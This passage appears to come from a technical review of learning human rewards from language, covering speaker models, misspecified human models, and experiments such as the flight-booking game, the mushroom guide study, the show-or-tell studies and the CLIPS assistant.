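The sum runs over every c′ in C. A sentence has no reward of its own, so the formula uses a grounding ψ, which maps each choice to the robot behaviour it stands for. If a choice fits several behaviours, r(ψ(c)) is their average reward.

| Evidence | What the person chose from | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours shown | The one picked |
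| Demonstration | Everything the person could have done | What they did |
| Off switch | Switching the robot off or leaving it on | Stopping there or carrying on |
| Utterance | Everything they could have said | Any behaviour that fits the words, all equally likely |
| State of a room | Every state that people could have left it in | Past behaviour that ends in this state |

When β is large, the formula reduces to inequalities like those in the flight example. An agent can also combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, if the kinds of evidence are independent given the reward.

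Inferring a reward from an utterance depends mostly on what else the person could have said. A robot that stands still has obeyed "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said that instead. Jeon and colleagues call this account equivalent to Frank and Goodman's Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model. The two have the same structure, but Jeon and colleagues' speaker judges an utterance by the reward of the behaviour it leads to, while the RSA speaker judges it by what the listener comes to believe.

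Because of that difference, two utterances that stand for the same behaviour have the same probability under every reward function, so the choice between them carries no information about the reward. If the only JetBlue flight on the list also arrives last, the formula leads to the same inference whether the user asks for "the JetBlue flight" or "the late flight".

### A speaker who both requests and describes

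The speaker model of Lin and colleagues keeps this information by giving the reward two routes to the words:

p(u|θ, M) = α · p_action(u|θ, M) + (1 − α) · p_reward(u|θ)

Here θ is the list of reward weights and M is the context, which in the flight game is the option set. The first term covers words chosen to get the right flight booked now. It is a sum over the flights ξ on offer:

p_action(u|θ, M) = Σ p_refer(u|ξ, M) · p_opt(ξ|θ, M)

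The factor p_opt is the probability that a user with weights θ wants flight ξ, again following the noisy chooser. Lin and colleagues set the noise to zero because their speakers nearly always referred to the best flight. The factor p_refer is the probability that the user picks out ξ with the words u. As with the RSA speaker, this probability is higher for words that would lead a base listener to ξ. The base listener is an ordinary model trained to follow instructions.

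The second term, p_reward, models words chosen to describe the user's tastes. It is a network trained on pairs of reward weights and utterances, and it does not take the option set as input. Lin and colleagues call α the speaker's "nearsightedness" and set it to 0.5 in their full model.

The listener starts from a uniform prior over θ and updates after each utterance:

p(θ|u₁, …, uᵢ) ∝ p(uᵢ|θ, Mᵢ) · p(θ|u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)

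Setting α = 1 gives the older two-stage method, which maps words to an action and then infers a reward from the action. To see this, suppose the words fit only one flight, ξ*. Then p_refer is zero for every other flight and the sum has a single term, p_refer(u|ξ*, M) · p_opt(ξ*|θ, M). The first factor is the same for every θ, so it cancels when the listener normalises, leaving

p(θ|u, M) ∝ p_opt(ξ*|θ, M) · p(θ)

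This is what an IRL method would conclude if the user had clicked on ξ* without saying anything. Lin and colleagues attribute this assumption to a 2015 system by James MacGlashan and colleagues and to Fu and colleagues' house experiments, although neither had an explicit speaker model. The assumption did little harm in those cases because commands such as "go to the red door" state the goal in full, whereas requests for flights usually don't. In the example that opens Lin and colleagues' paper, a user asks for the JetBlue flight, which is also expensive, and an agent that learns only from the booking will infer that the user may prefer expensive flights.

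### The JetBlue flight that arrives last

In one list, the only JetBlue flight is also the latest to arrive. The agent knows that the user likes either JetBlue or arriving late, and considers the two equally likely. The user wants this flight in either case, and "the JetBlue flight" and "the late flight" identify it equally well. So p_action gives "the JetBlue flight" a probability of 0.5 in both cases, and an agent with α = 1 learns nothing from hearing it.

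Now suppose that a user describing their tastes would say "JetBlue" with probability 0.9 if they like JetBlue and 0.1 if they like late arrivals. With α = 0.5, the probability of the utterance is

- 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70 for the user who likes JetBlue
- 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30 for the user who likes late arrivals

With equal priors, the agent now assigns a probability of 0.70 to the user liking JetBlue. If it next has to choose between a morning JetBlue flight and a late Delta flight, it books JetBlue, whereas an agent with α = 1 has to guess.

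The action term still matters when some users would want a different flight. Suppose a third possible user only wants the lowest fare, and the JetBlue flight is not the cheapest. This user would never request it, so p_action is 0. Let p_reward for "JetBlue" be 0.1. With equal priors over the three users, the agent's beliefs are as follows.

| The user likes | α = 1 (action only) | α = 0.5 | α = 0 (description only) |
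|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Late arrivals | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Low fares | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The requested flight is evidence against the low-fare user, and the wording is evidence against the late-arrival user. Only the full model learns from both. It still gives the low-fare user some probability, even though that user would never ask for this flight, because its formula adds the two terms. This amounts to assuming that the speaker chooses at random each time whether to request a flight or describe their preferences. When the speaker is describing, it doesn't matter which flight the words pick out.

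The update also treats every utterance as independent evidence. If the user says "the JetBlue flight" for three such lists in a row, the agent's confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.84 to 0.93. This increase is justified if the user chooses the words anew each time, but too large if they are repeating a phrase that worked.

### How far ahead the speaker is looking

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) derive the choice between requesting and describing from the speaker's goal. Their speaker is a guide who gives one piece of advice to a tourist picking mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of its colour (green +2, red 0, blue −2) and its texture (spotted +1, solid 0, striped −1). There are nine kinds, and each patch holds three of them. The tourist takes one mushroom from the patch in front of them and one from each later patch, which the guide can't see.

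An instruction names a kind of mushroom, for example "take the spotted red one". A literal listener takes that mushroom if it is available and otherwise picks at random. Sumers and colleagues call an instruction a partial policy because it specifies the action only in some situations. A description gives the weight of one feature, such as "spotted is +1". The literal listener discards every set of weights that conflicts with the description, then usually picks the mushroom with the highest expected value.

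The guide scores an utterance by the value of the mushrooms it leads to:

U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

U_present is the expected value in the current patch, and U_future is the average over all possible patches. H is the speaker's horizon, the number of choices the listener will make based on this one utterance.

Suppose the current patch holds a spotted, a solid and a striped red mushroom. Applying the definitions to three true utterances gives these scores:

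| Utterance | U_present | U_future | U at H = 1 | U at H = 2 | U at H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.86 | **0.71** | 0.64 |
| "Green is +2" | 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.00 | 0.64 | **0.96** |

If the listener has only one choice to make, the instruction is best because it secures the best mushroom in the patch. If there are two choices, it is better for the guide to describe the texture that is relevant to both. If there are four, the best advice is about green mushrooms, even though none are in sight. Sumers and colleagues found the same shift when they simulated all 84 possible patches. They also found that larger patches favour instructions when there are few choices to make, because a single feature is less likely to identify the best mushroom.

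Much of the instruction's low score comes from how the literal listener behaves when the named mushroom is missing. Any one kind appears in only a third of patches, and in the rest the listener picks at random. Under this rule, even the best instruction for the long run, "take the spotted green one", has a U_future of only 0.75. If the listener instead fell back on a mushroom that shares the named one's colour or texture, the same instruction would score 1.39, more than the best true description at 1.28. The simulations therefore compare descriptions with instructions that the listener was built not to generalise, whereas a trained policy may well generalise them, as a person would.

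A pragmatic listener uses the instruction as evidence about the weights, so it doesn't need such a rule. It infers the weights by working backwards from the guide's utility, as L₁ does in RSA, and can then value mushrooms that nobody has mentioned. In the data Sumers and colleagues collected from people, the benefit of pragmatic listening came almost entirely from instructions.

The horizon H plays much the same role as α in the model of Lin and colleagues, with H = 1 corresponding to α = 1, but the two models combine present and future utility differently. Sumers and colleagues add the two utilities before exponentiating, so the speaker's probabilities contain a product, and an utterance that does badly on either one becomes less likely. Their speaker tries to serve both purposes with each utterance rather than choosing one at random.

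Their speaker chooses utterances only for their results, so it will also say something false if that helps. "Spotted is +2" is false, but it makes the slightly erratic listener choose spotted mushrooms more reliably and scores higher than the truth on both counts (0.99 and 0.64). The people in their experiment mostly told the truth.

### When the speaker model is wrong

A pragmatic listener draws conclusions from what the speaker didn't say, so it must know what the speaker would otherwise have said. If the booking page in the flight example printed airline names in large type, and both kinds of user therefore said "the JetBlue flight" eight times in ten, the words would carry no information about which user was speaking. But an agent that still relied on 0.9 and 0.1 would reach 0.70 after one request and 0.93 after three.

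In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is worse for a robot to assume that a person is teaching when they aren't, or to assume that they aren't when they are. In their setup, a human demonstrates a route and a robot infers the reward from it. A literal human simply takes a good route, and a literal robot assumes that the human is doing this. A pedagogic human takes the route that best teaches a literal robot the reward, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the human is doing that.

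Suppose a robot doesn't know whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is forbidden, everyone takes the pavement. If it is allowed, a literal human takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, but a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot sees someone on the pavement. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes the human is literal puts the probability that grass is forbidden at 2/3, while one that assumes the human is pedagogic is certain of it. If the person was only walking home, that certainty is unjustified.

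They prove a general ranking. Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic human, R₀ and R₁ for the corresponding robots, and U for the payoff they share:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first step holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, the second because H₁ does at least as well as H₀ with a literal robot, and the third because R₀ is the best response to H₀. So treating a literal person as a teacher is never better than treating a teacher as literal. The proof applies to any game in which both sides have the same payoff, including games where the human talks. It also ranks the matched pedagogic pair (H₁, R₁) first, so there is still a case for pragmatic listening when the speaker model is accurate.

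A more accurate speaker model does not always help, though. Milli and Dragan found that the pedagogic robot did no better than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach, although the pedagogic model predicted those people's behaviour better. They explain how this is possible with a small example, which works equally well with words. Two kinds of user choose among three phrases, and a data set contains nine utterances:

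| | Phrase 1 | Phrase 2 | Phrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A, times said | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| User B, times said | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One model of the speakers matches these frequencies exactly. Another matches user A's but swaps user B's, putting phrase 2 at 2/3 and phrase 3 at 1/3. The accurate model makes the data four times as probable. But phrases 1 and 3 identify the user under both models, so the listener can be wrong only about the three uses of phrase 2. The accurate model gives each user a probability of 1/2 there, so its chance of getting all three right is 1/8, or 0.125. The inaccurate model favours user B, who does use phrase 2 more often, and its chance is 4/27, or 0.148. This advantage depends on user B speaking twice as often as user A while the listener assumes equal priors, so better priors would remove it. The example still shows that a good fit to people's words does not guarantee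 good inferences about their rewards.

Sumers and colleagues respond to the risk by having the listener infer the horizon along with the weights w:

L₁(w|s, u) ∝ Σ S₁(u|w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w)

In this formula, s is the current patch and the sum runs over possible horizons. An instruction suggests that the speaker has a short horizon, so the listener generalises from it more cautiously than from a description, which suggests a longer horizon. With utterances from people, this listener did better than listeners that assumed a fixed horizon.

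Milli and Dragan had tried something similar, a robot whose model of the human mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour, and found no improvement. The results may differ because an instruction and a description look different, so a single utterance gives evidence of the speaker's horizon, while a walk along the pavement looks the same whether or not the walker is teaching. Inferring the horizon only protects against errors about the horizon, so it would not help with the large type on the booking page.

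That error concerns the alternatives the speaker had in mind. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper bag. A robot that assumes they saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging and high prices. In simulated grid worlds, such errors usually left the robot's behaviour unchanged. The worst results came when the person had overlooked the best option and also had options the robot didn't know about. In the extreme case, the robot takes the person's choice for the worst one available and learns the opposite of the true reward.

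Language makes it harder to compare a person's choice with the alternatives, because nobody can list everything a person might have said. Lin and colleagues use a fixed list of short utterances from their training data. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), which tests how well language models interpret clues, uses a language model both to propose the alternatives and to act as the literal listener. In both cases, the listener compares what the user said with phrases the user may never have considered.

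How much a small error in the model of the human distorts the inferred reward depends on the kind of error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Their construction is contrived, since it alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. They also prove that if both the true and the assumed behaviour are strongly log-concave in the reward weights, the expected squared error in the weights is at most a constant times the average error in the model. Roughly, this condition means that an action that becomes less likely as a weight rises can't become more likely as the weight rises further.

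Many simulated biases satisfied the condition, but the speaker model of Lin and colleagues does not in general. With noise-free choice, the probability of "the JetBlue flight" drops suddenly at the weights where another flight becomes the best, and can then level off or rise again. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, characterise exactly which departures from the assumed behaviour keep the error in the reward below a given threshold, and conclude that very mild departures can cause very large errors. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that a person was noisily rational did much more harm than the person's biases did when the robot knew about them.

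Even the reassuring theorem bounds only the distance between the inferred and true weights. Hong and colleagues explain that they could not bound the loss in a new environment without knowing something about it, because in some environments a small disagreement between two reward functions leads to a large difference in results.

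## Experiments with human speakers

The speaker models predict that a person's wording carries information about what they value, in addition to the action they request. Researchers have tested this mostly in small online games, where they assign the preferences and so can check exactly how much a listener has learned.

### The flight-booking game

Lin and colleagues built their flight game, FlightPref, to compare listeners that learn from the wording of a request, from the flight it refers to, or from both. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly paired them as customer and assistant. Only the customer saw the eight weights for features such as carrier, price and stops. Each weight took a random value from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so some customers had to act as if they preferred higher prices or more stops.

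Each game lasted six rounds, with three new flights in each. In the first round, the customer said which flight they wanted. In later rounds, the assistant could either book a flight without another request or ask for one. A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100 and asking lost 20, which gave the customer a reason to word early requests in a way that would help later. The workers produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games, about three per game. Some helped only with the current set of flights ("i like the flight that is $64"), and some almost purely described the customer's preferences ("anything but american"). Many did a little of both, such as "one stop that is short".

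Lin and colleagues then put models in the assistant's place. Each model went through a game's utterances and option sets in order and updated its estimate of the weights after each one. It then chose one flight from each of 1,000 random sets of three, with no further help from the customer. Held-out accuracy is the share of these sets in which the model's estimated weights and the customer's true weights rank the same flight first. Guessing would give about 33%.

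| Listener | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Action-only (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Reward-only (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Better of action-only and reward-only in each round | 62.9% |
| Knows one weight exactly | 43.0% |
| Knows two weights exactly | 51.5% |
| Knows three weights exactly | 60.2% |
| Knows four weights exactly | 64.7% |

For comparison, the last four rows show results for a listener that Lin and colleagues gave the true values of a few randomly chosen weights and no information about the rest. The full model chose about as well as a listener given three of the eight weights. It need not have inferred three weights exactly to do this, because speakers tended to mention the features with the most extreme weights, and rough estimates of those can be more useful than exact values for features picked at random.

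The full model's lead over the action-only listener was generally largest after few utterances. Its lead over the reward-only listener generally grew as the game went on, and was statistically significant only after five or more utterances. These patterns partly reflect how much each kind of evidence reveals about the customer's preferences. Identifying one of the 5⁸ (390,625) possible lists of weights takes about 18.6 bits. Learning which of three flights the customer wants gives at most 1.6 bits, so six requests give less than 10. An agent can choose well without knowing every weight, but it starts slowly if it learns only from requested flights. A single detailed sentence can cover half the features at once. In later rounds, however, people tended to mention the same prominent ones again, while each newly requested flight gave new evidence about all eight features.

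The 62.9% comes from an ideal switch, which uses whichever of the two simpler listeners does better in that round. No real agent could do this without knowing the true weights, but the result shows how much performance is lost by treating every utterance as the same mixture of request and description. After the single utterance "the cheaper the better", the action-only listener was 37 percentage points ahead. The reward-only listener was 52 points ahead after a single long utterance in which the speaker ruled out Delta and American and praised long stopovers.

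Lin and colleagues also tried two networks that predict the reward weights directly from the utterance, without modelling what else the speaker might have said. They reached 53.6% and 52.7%. The fairest comparison is with the reward-only listener, which also ignores the option set. This comparison suggests that modelling the speaker's alternatives adds four or five percentage points.

Under the game's scoring, an agent that always books unaided must be right 64% of the time to do better than one that always asks. None of the listeners that learned from people's words reached that accuracy on average, and neither did the ideal switch, so a sensible agent would still ask unless it was unusually confident.

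### What the flight game compared

The action-only listener also infers a reward, from the flight the customer requests. The 6.3-point gap between it and the full model therefore measures how much the wording helps in inferring the reward. It doesn't measure the advantage of a reward over a policy, because Lin and colleagues never tested an instruction-following policy on a new set of flights.

The study's base listener is a policy that maps language to actions, and it picked the right flight 74% of the time from the set that the utterance was about. It could easily have been tested on an old utterance paired with a new set of flights. "Jetblue one" might carry over fairly well for customers who care mostly about the airline, but "the flight that is $64" would not carry over at all. A stronger baseline would be a network trained on whole games to predict the customer's next choice. The study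 reports results for neither, so it is unclear how close a policy could come to its 59.1%.

The base listener's errors also hurt the performance of the action-only listener, which learns from the wrong flight in about a quarter of rounds. When Lin and colleagues skipped the rounds where the base listener was wrong, the full model's lead over the reward-only listener after six utterances grew from about two points to six. They point out that a booking page could let customers click on the flight they want. With clicks, the requested flight would be much better evidence, and the reward-only listener might lose its lead over the action-only one.

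The experiment made inference easier than it would be for a real assistant, because the listener model was given the correct form of the reward, a weighted sum of eight known features, and the correct prior, in which every combination of weights was equally likely. Real travellers have their own preferences, which are harder to check but more predictable, since most people prefer cheaper flights. Assigning preferences may also affect how people talk. One customer wrote that "price and number of stops are a bad factor for me", which sounds like someone reading from a table of weights.

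The evaluation used only the 91 games with the highest scores, about one in nine. Pairs scored well when the assistant could book correctly without asking, which is easiest when the customer has described their tastes early and clearly, so this selection probably favours the listeners that use the wording. The instructions probably favour them too, because they asked workers to imagine an assistant who gradually gets to know a customer, and people who only want today's flight have less reason to describe their tastes.

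### Guides with short and long horizons

Sumers and colleagues (2022) used their mushroom experiment to test directly whether people explain more when they expect the listener to act alone. They recruited 119 people on the online platform Prolific and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each played the guide for 28 tourists, which gave 2,772 utterances. The guide saw the tourist's first patch of three mushrooms and knew whether the tourist would visit zero, one or three more patches, for a horizon of 1, 2 or 4 choices. Guides picked their advice from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions. They knew that a tourist who couldn't find the named mushroom would pick at random, and they never saw how their advice turned out.

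The guides mostly gave instructions when the tourist had one choice to make and descriptions when there were more, as the speaker model predicts. The change was large between horizons 1 and 2 and barely significant between 2 and 4 (p = 0.04). The guides' habits varied considerably, but 93 of the 99 gave both kinds of advice.

Sumers and colleagues then gave the same utterances to the literal listener and to four pragmatic listeners that differ only in the horizon they attribute to the guide.

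| Listener | Future reward | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes horizon 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes horizon 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Future reward is U_future from the previous section, the average value over all possible patches. Picking at random scores 0 and always picking the best scores 1.75. The listener that inferred the horizon scored 0.01 higher than the one that knew it, a difference too small to matter but statistically reliable. Sumers and colleagues take this as a sign that people didn't quite follow the theory even when the experiment fixed their horizon. Assuming that every guide was looking four choices ahead lost little of the benefit, whereas assuming that none looked beyond the present patch lost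 most of it.

Regret is the total value lost over 25 choices compared with always taking the best mushroom. Here the listener also learned from experience how good each mushroom it took was. Advice reduced regret even for the literal listener, but that listener followed it too rigidly. In 57% of the instructions, the guides named a mushroom that was not the best kind overall, often because the best kind wasn't in the patch. The literal listener kept taking the named mushroom wherever it appeared, even after its own experience indicated that another was better. For a pragmatic listener, later experience can outweigh the instruction.

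This comes closer than the flight game to comparing a reward with a policy, because an instruction taken literally is a policy for some patches. Inferring weights from an instruction instead of obeying it raised future reward by 0.42 on average. But Sumers and colleagues didn't test a policy that chose a similar mushroom, instead of a random one, when the named one was missing. Such a policy might close much of the gap.

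With descriptions, pragmatic inference lowered future reward by 0.07. The pragmatic listener assumes that guides exaggerate when it helps, so after "spotted is +1" it still assigns some probability to a true value of +2. But the guides hardly ever exaggerated, so this correction was unnecessary. They regularly chose a true description over a false one that would have earned the tourist more. The attention checks may have encouraged honesty, because guides had to pick a feature's true value in at least seven of eight check trials to stay in the sample. However, those trials offered only −1 and +1, so they would have caught people who got the sign wrong, not people inclined to exaggerate. A speaker model that gives some weight to truthfulness would let the listener draw stronger conclusions from descriptions.

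### Feedback in people's own words

When people aren't limited to a menu of phrases, they also praise, complain and leave things half said. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had 104 pairs of Mechanical Turk workers play a game in which one player, the learner, steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes. Only the other player, the teacher, could see what each object was worth, from −10 to 10. After each eight-second level, the teacher could type anything. An object's colour determined whether its value was positive or negative, and its shape determined the magnitude.

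Over ten levels, teachers gave praise or criticism in 63% of rounds and descriptions in 34%, usually starting with descriptions and moving to praise as the learner improved. They said what the learner should have done in only 6% of rounds. The best route through a level was hard to put into words, so this low rate doesn't show that people dislike giving instructions.

To learn from all these kinds of speech at once, the researchers reduce each message to two things: how positive it is (ζ) and which features it is about (f). They then look for weights w that explain the tone:

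ζ ≈ f · w

If the teacher types "good job", f counts the features of the objects the robot has just collected. If the teacher types "top left would have been better", f counts the features of the objects in that corner, and if the message is "the light-blue squares are high valued", f marks light-blue squares. A Bayesian regression then updates the weights after each message, so praise for one route becomes evidence about colours and shapes that the robot will encounter elsewhere.

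The researchers tested three such learners. A literal model used only the explicit tone. A pragmatic model added two hand-written rules, which were that a bare mention such as "pink circles" counts as praise and that features nobody mentions are probably not worth collecting. The third was a small neural network trained on the human games to predict the weights directly from the message and the robot's behaviour. The researchers paired each of 148 new participants with one of the models.

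| Learner | Average score, as a percentage of the best possible |
|---|---|
| Literal model | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic model | 42.8 |
| Human learners (first experiment) | 44.3 |

The pragmatic model came close to the human learners, even though the people had also seen their running score. But its rules suit this game unusually well. A user who asks for "the JetBlue flight" hasn't mentioned price, and a listener that inferred from this that low prices are bad would make serious mistakes.

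In a more direct test of transfer, the models learned from messages drawn at random from many teachers and then played 100 levels of their own. The pragmatic model scored 58.2 when it learned from descriptions alone, 50.4 from praise and criticism, and 31.7 from remarks about what the robot should have done. These remarks are the closest to instructions, and they transferred worst partly because the model handles them crudely, spreading the credit over everything in the corner that the teacher named.

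The extra pragmatic rules helped most with descriptions here, whereas in the mushroom experiment pragmatic inference helped with instructions and slightly hurt with descriptions. This is probably because the menus in the mushroom experiment made guides attach a number to every description, which left little to infer, while a teacher typing freely would write "pink circles" and trust the learner to work out that pink circles are good.

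None of the models in this study is an instruction-following policy either. The neural network maps language directly to a list of reward weights rather than to actions. With live teachers, it did no better than the literal model. It gained the most from pooled messages, which Sumers and colleagues attribute to its sensitivity to individual teachers' quirks.

### Telling compared with showing

The theorems about inverse reinforcement learning concern a demonstrator who acts without speaking. To find out when words are better evidence than demonstrations, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments with a similar collecting game in *Show or tell?*. Objects now differed in colour, shape and fill, and each was worth +1 or −1. After each of ten levels, the teacher either sent a chat message or replayed the level while the learner watched. At the end, the learner had to state the value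 of all eight kinds of object.

The first experiment (416 people) varied the rule that made an object good. The easiest rule depended on one feature, such as colour. A harder one combined two features (for example, filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes were good and all others bad), and the hardest involved all three. People learned better from language than from demonstrations overall, and the advantage grew as the rules got harder. The published regression implies that the odds of a correct answer with language were about 1.2 times those with demonstrations for the easiest rule, 2.3 times for the middle one and 3.6 times for the hardest. People who learned from demonstrations also tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.045).

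The middle rule also shows a limit of the linear reward functions in the flight and mushroom studies. If filled pink and hollow blue are good while hollow pink and filled blue are bad, no choice of separate weights for colour and fill gives the right answers. A person can state the rule in five words, but a listener with a linear reward function needs a feature for the combination of colour and fill to represent it.

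In the second experiment (568 people), some teachers could see which objects were good but not their colour, shape or fill. Those who taught through language could only write messages like "top left the top 2 are negative", which are of no use on the next level. Their partners learned much less about the objects, and even with the easiest rule these pairs scored worse than pairs who used demonstrations. The restriction hardly affected demonstrations, because a teacher can show the best route without knowing how the learner sees the objects. Three quarters of the demonstrations achieved the highest possible score for their level. Teachers found demonstrating easy, but learners found it hard to infer the rule from the demonstrations.

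The advantage of words therefore depends on the speaker and the listener sharing the features that matter. Flight customers and assistants both know the words "JetBlue" and "nonstop". A person talking to a robot may have no words for the features its network detects in a camera image, and would then be in much the same position as the teachers who could see only locations.

An earlier study by the same group, *Show or Tell?* (2020), found a similar trade-off between the robustness of demonstration and the precision of language. Many teachers who could see everything named the most valuable objects immediately ("pink circles") but mentioned other useful facts, such as that triangles are worthless, only later or not at all. The flight customers similarly kept returning to their strongest likes and dislikes. A listener that learns only from words may therefore not learn the middling weights,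 which decide choices between options of similar value.

*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reproduced the effect of task difficulty with neural networks that had to invent their own signals. Demonstrations worked better on easy tasks and language on harder ones. This makes it less likely that the human result comes only from people's familiarity with words, but the simulated "language" is far simpler than English.

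### Requests that are part of a plan

All the experiments so far treat the choice as a single step, or nearly so. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) instead uses tasks in which a person and an assistant have to act in sequence. In a grid world of locked doors, a person wants one of four gems and can ask the assistant to fetch keys or open doors of matching colours. In VirtualHome, a household simulator, the person might set three plates on a table and ask for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that it should bring three of each.

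The CLIPS system assumes that the person has a plan for both themselves and the assistant, carries out their own part and mentions a few important steps of the assistant's part. For every possible goal, CLIPS computes such a plan and calculates how probable the person's movements and words would be under it, using a language model for the words. It then takes the action with the lowest expected cost over the goals that remain plausible. If someone asks for one red key but would need two to reach the gem they seem to be after, CLIPS fetches both.

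The researchers compared CLIPS with versions that used only the person's words or only their movements. They also compared it with a literal assistant, which turns the instruction into a command and plans how to carry it out without considering the goal. They used 30 grid-world problems and 25 household ones. Plan lengths in the table are relative to CLIPS.

| Assistant | Probability given to true goal, grid world | Plan length, grid world | Probability given to true goal, household | Plan length, household |
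|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Movements only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Literal | – | 1.55 | – | 1.48 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | – | – | – |

The "movements only" version uses the person's own steps, which are a separate source of evidence from their words. This differs from the action-only listener in the flight game, which learns from the action that the words request. Movements alone did little better than the 0.25 that guessing among four gems would give, but they made the words much more informative. For example, "Can you pass me the red key?" is ambiguous when there are three red keys, unless the listener has noticed where the speaker is heading.

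Of these studies, this one compares goal inference with instruction following most directly, because it includes a literal assistant. That assistant's plans took about one and a half times as long as those of CLIPS. In the grid world, 65% of the keys and doors it chose were correct, and it chose 54% of those it should have. Both figures were 97% for CLIPS. However, each problem takes place in the scene where the person gives the instruction and ends once they have the gem, so the study does not test whether anything carries over to another environment. It does show that knowing the goal helps an assistant interpret and complete an instruction in that scene.

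The test also suited CLIPS, because Tan and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves, based on what people had said in exploratory studies, and designed many of the problems around an ambiguity or omission that a literal reading can't resolve. The person in each problem was a simulated agent, and real people took part as judges. A hundred of them each looked at 15 grid-world problems and said which gems the person might want and how the assistant should help. Their average answers correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for help, so CLIPS at least interpreted the instructions much as people did.

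CLIPS had the rules of both worlds and a short list of possible goals, and it checked every goal. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this approach breaks down as the list grows.

### Language models as listeners

The language networks in these studies are old. FlightPref used BERT, a text encoder from 2018, and CLIPS used early GPT-3-era models. Tan and colleagues also gave the grid-world problems to GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It did worse than every version of CLIPS, assigning a probability of 0.29 to the true goal. But it saw only the last frame of each scene and had one attempt, so the result is weak evidence about the models of 2026. In the flight game, a current model would very probably misread fewer than a quarter of the requests. That would help the action-only listener most, and the 5-point advantage of wording over requested flights may disappear.

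Newer studies give a language model similar tasks without first training it on the game. In *Value of Information* (2026), the prompt states that the user's preferences are fixed, lists earlier sets of three flights with the user's preferred flight in each, and asks for the best flight in a new set. This resembles the action-only listener, except that the model sees the user's choices directly and so avoids the listener's reading errors. Another prompt has the model write a multiple-choice question about one aspect of the user's preferences to ask before choosing.

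*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) uses the opposite kind of evidence, criteria that people write in ordinary language, as if briefing an assistant. A language model reads a person's criteria for a flight and has to find their favourite in a large set of realistic itineraries. The researchers check its answer against the person's own ranking rather than assigned preferences. They use the same method for headphones and for university exam timetables, with 4,938 timetables to choose from. However, the criteria describe preferences directly, and the flight prompts in *Value of Information* record choices without reasons. Repeating the FlightPref comparison with a current model would require requests that people made for a particular flight, and an experiment that varies whether the model sees their words, the flight they meant, or both.

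## Reward learning compared with copied policies in simulated houses, mazes and robots

The experiments with human speakers left out an obvious comparison with a trained policy given the same words in a new environment. Fu and colleagues included one in their 2019 house experiments. They trained one network to turn commands into rewards and another to turn them into actions, then tested both in houses not used in training. The learned reward performed much better, but the planner that used it had far more information about the new houses than the policy did.

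### Commands in 76 houses

The houses come from SUNCG, a collection of 3D indoor scenes. Fu and colleagues laid a grid over each house. The agent could step forward, turn left, turn right or interact with an object, and had 30 steps to finish a task. A program generated commands such as "go to the cup" or "move the cup to the bed" from a fixed grammar. The grammar left out directions such as "turn left", which would have removed the agent's need to plan. At each position, the agent received four small images, one for each compass direction, in which the simulator had labelled every object by type.

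Fu and colleagues used 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts, with 1,004 of the tasks for training. Another 236 tasks took place in the training houses but paired objects and places in new ways, and the remaining 173 took place in new houses.

The reward network takes the command and the four images and outputs a single number. Its training data included ten demonstrations per task, and each update works as follows. The method picks a task and uses the map of the house to compute the optimal policy for the current reward. It then compares how often that policy and the demonstrator take each action in each state, and changes the network's weights w in the direction

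Σ (ρ_demo(s, a) − ρ_w(s, a)) · ∇r_w(o(s), a, L)

ρ_demo and ρ_w are the two frequencies, o(s) is what the agent sees in state s, and L is the command. The reward rises in states the demonstrator visits more often than the computed policy does, and falls in states the demonstrator visits less often. The updates stop when the frequencies match. Training requires a map of every house, but the finished network requires only images and a command, so it can score views of an unmapped house.

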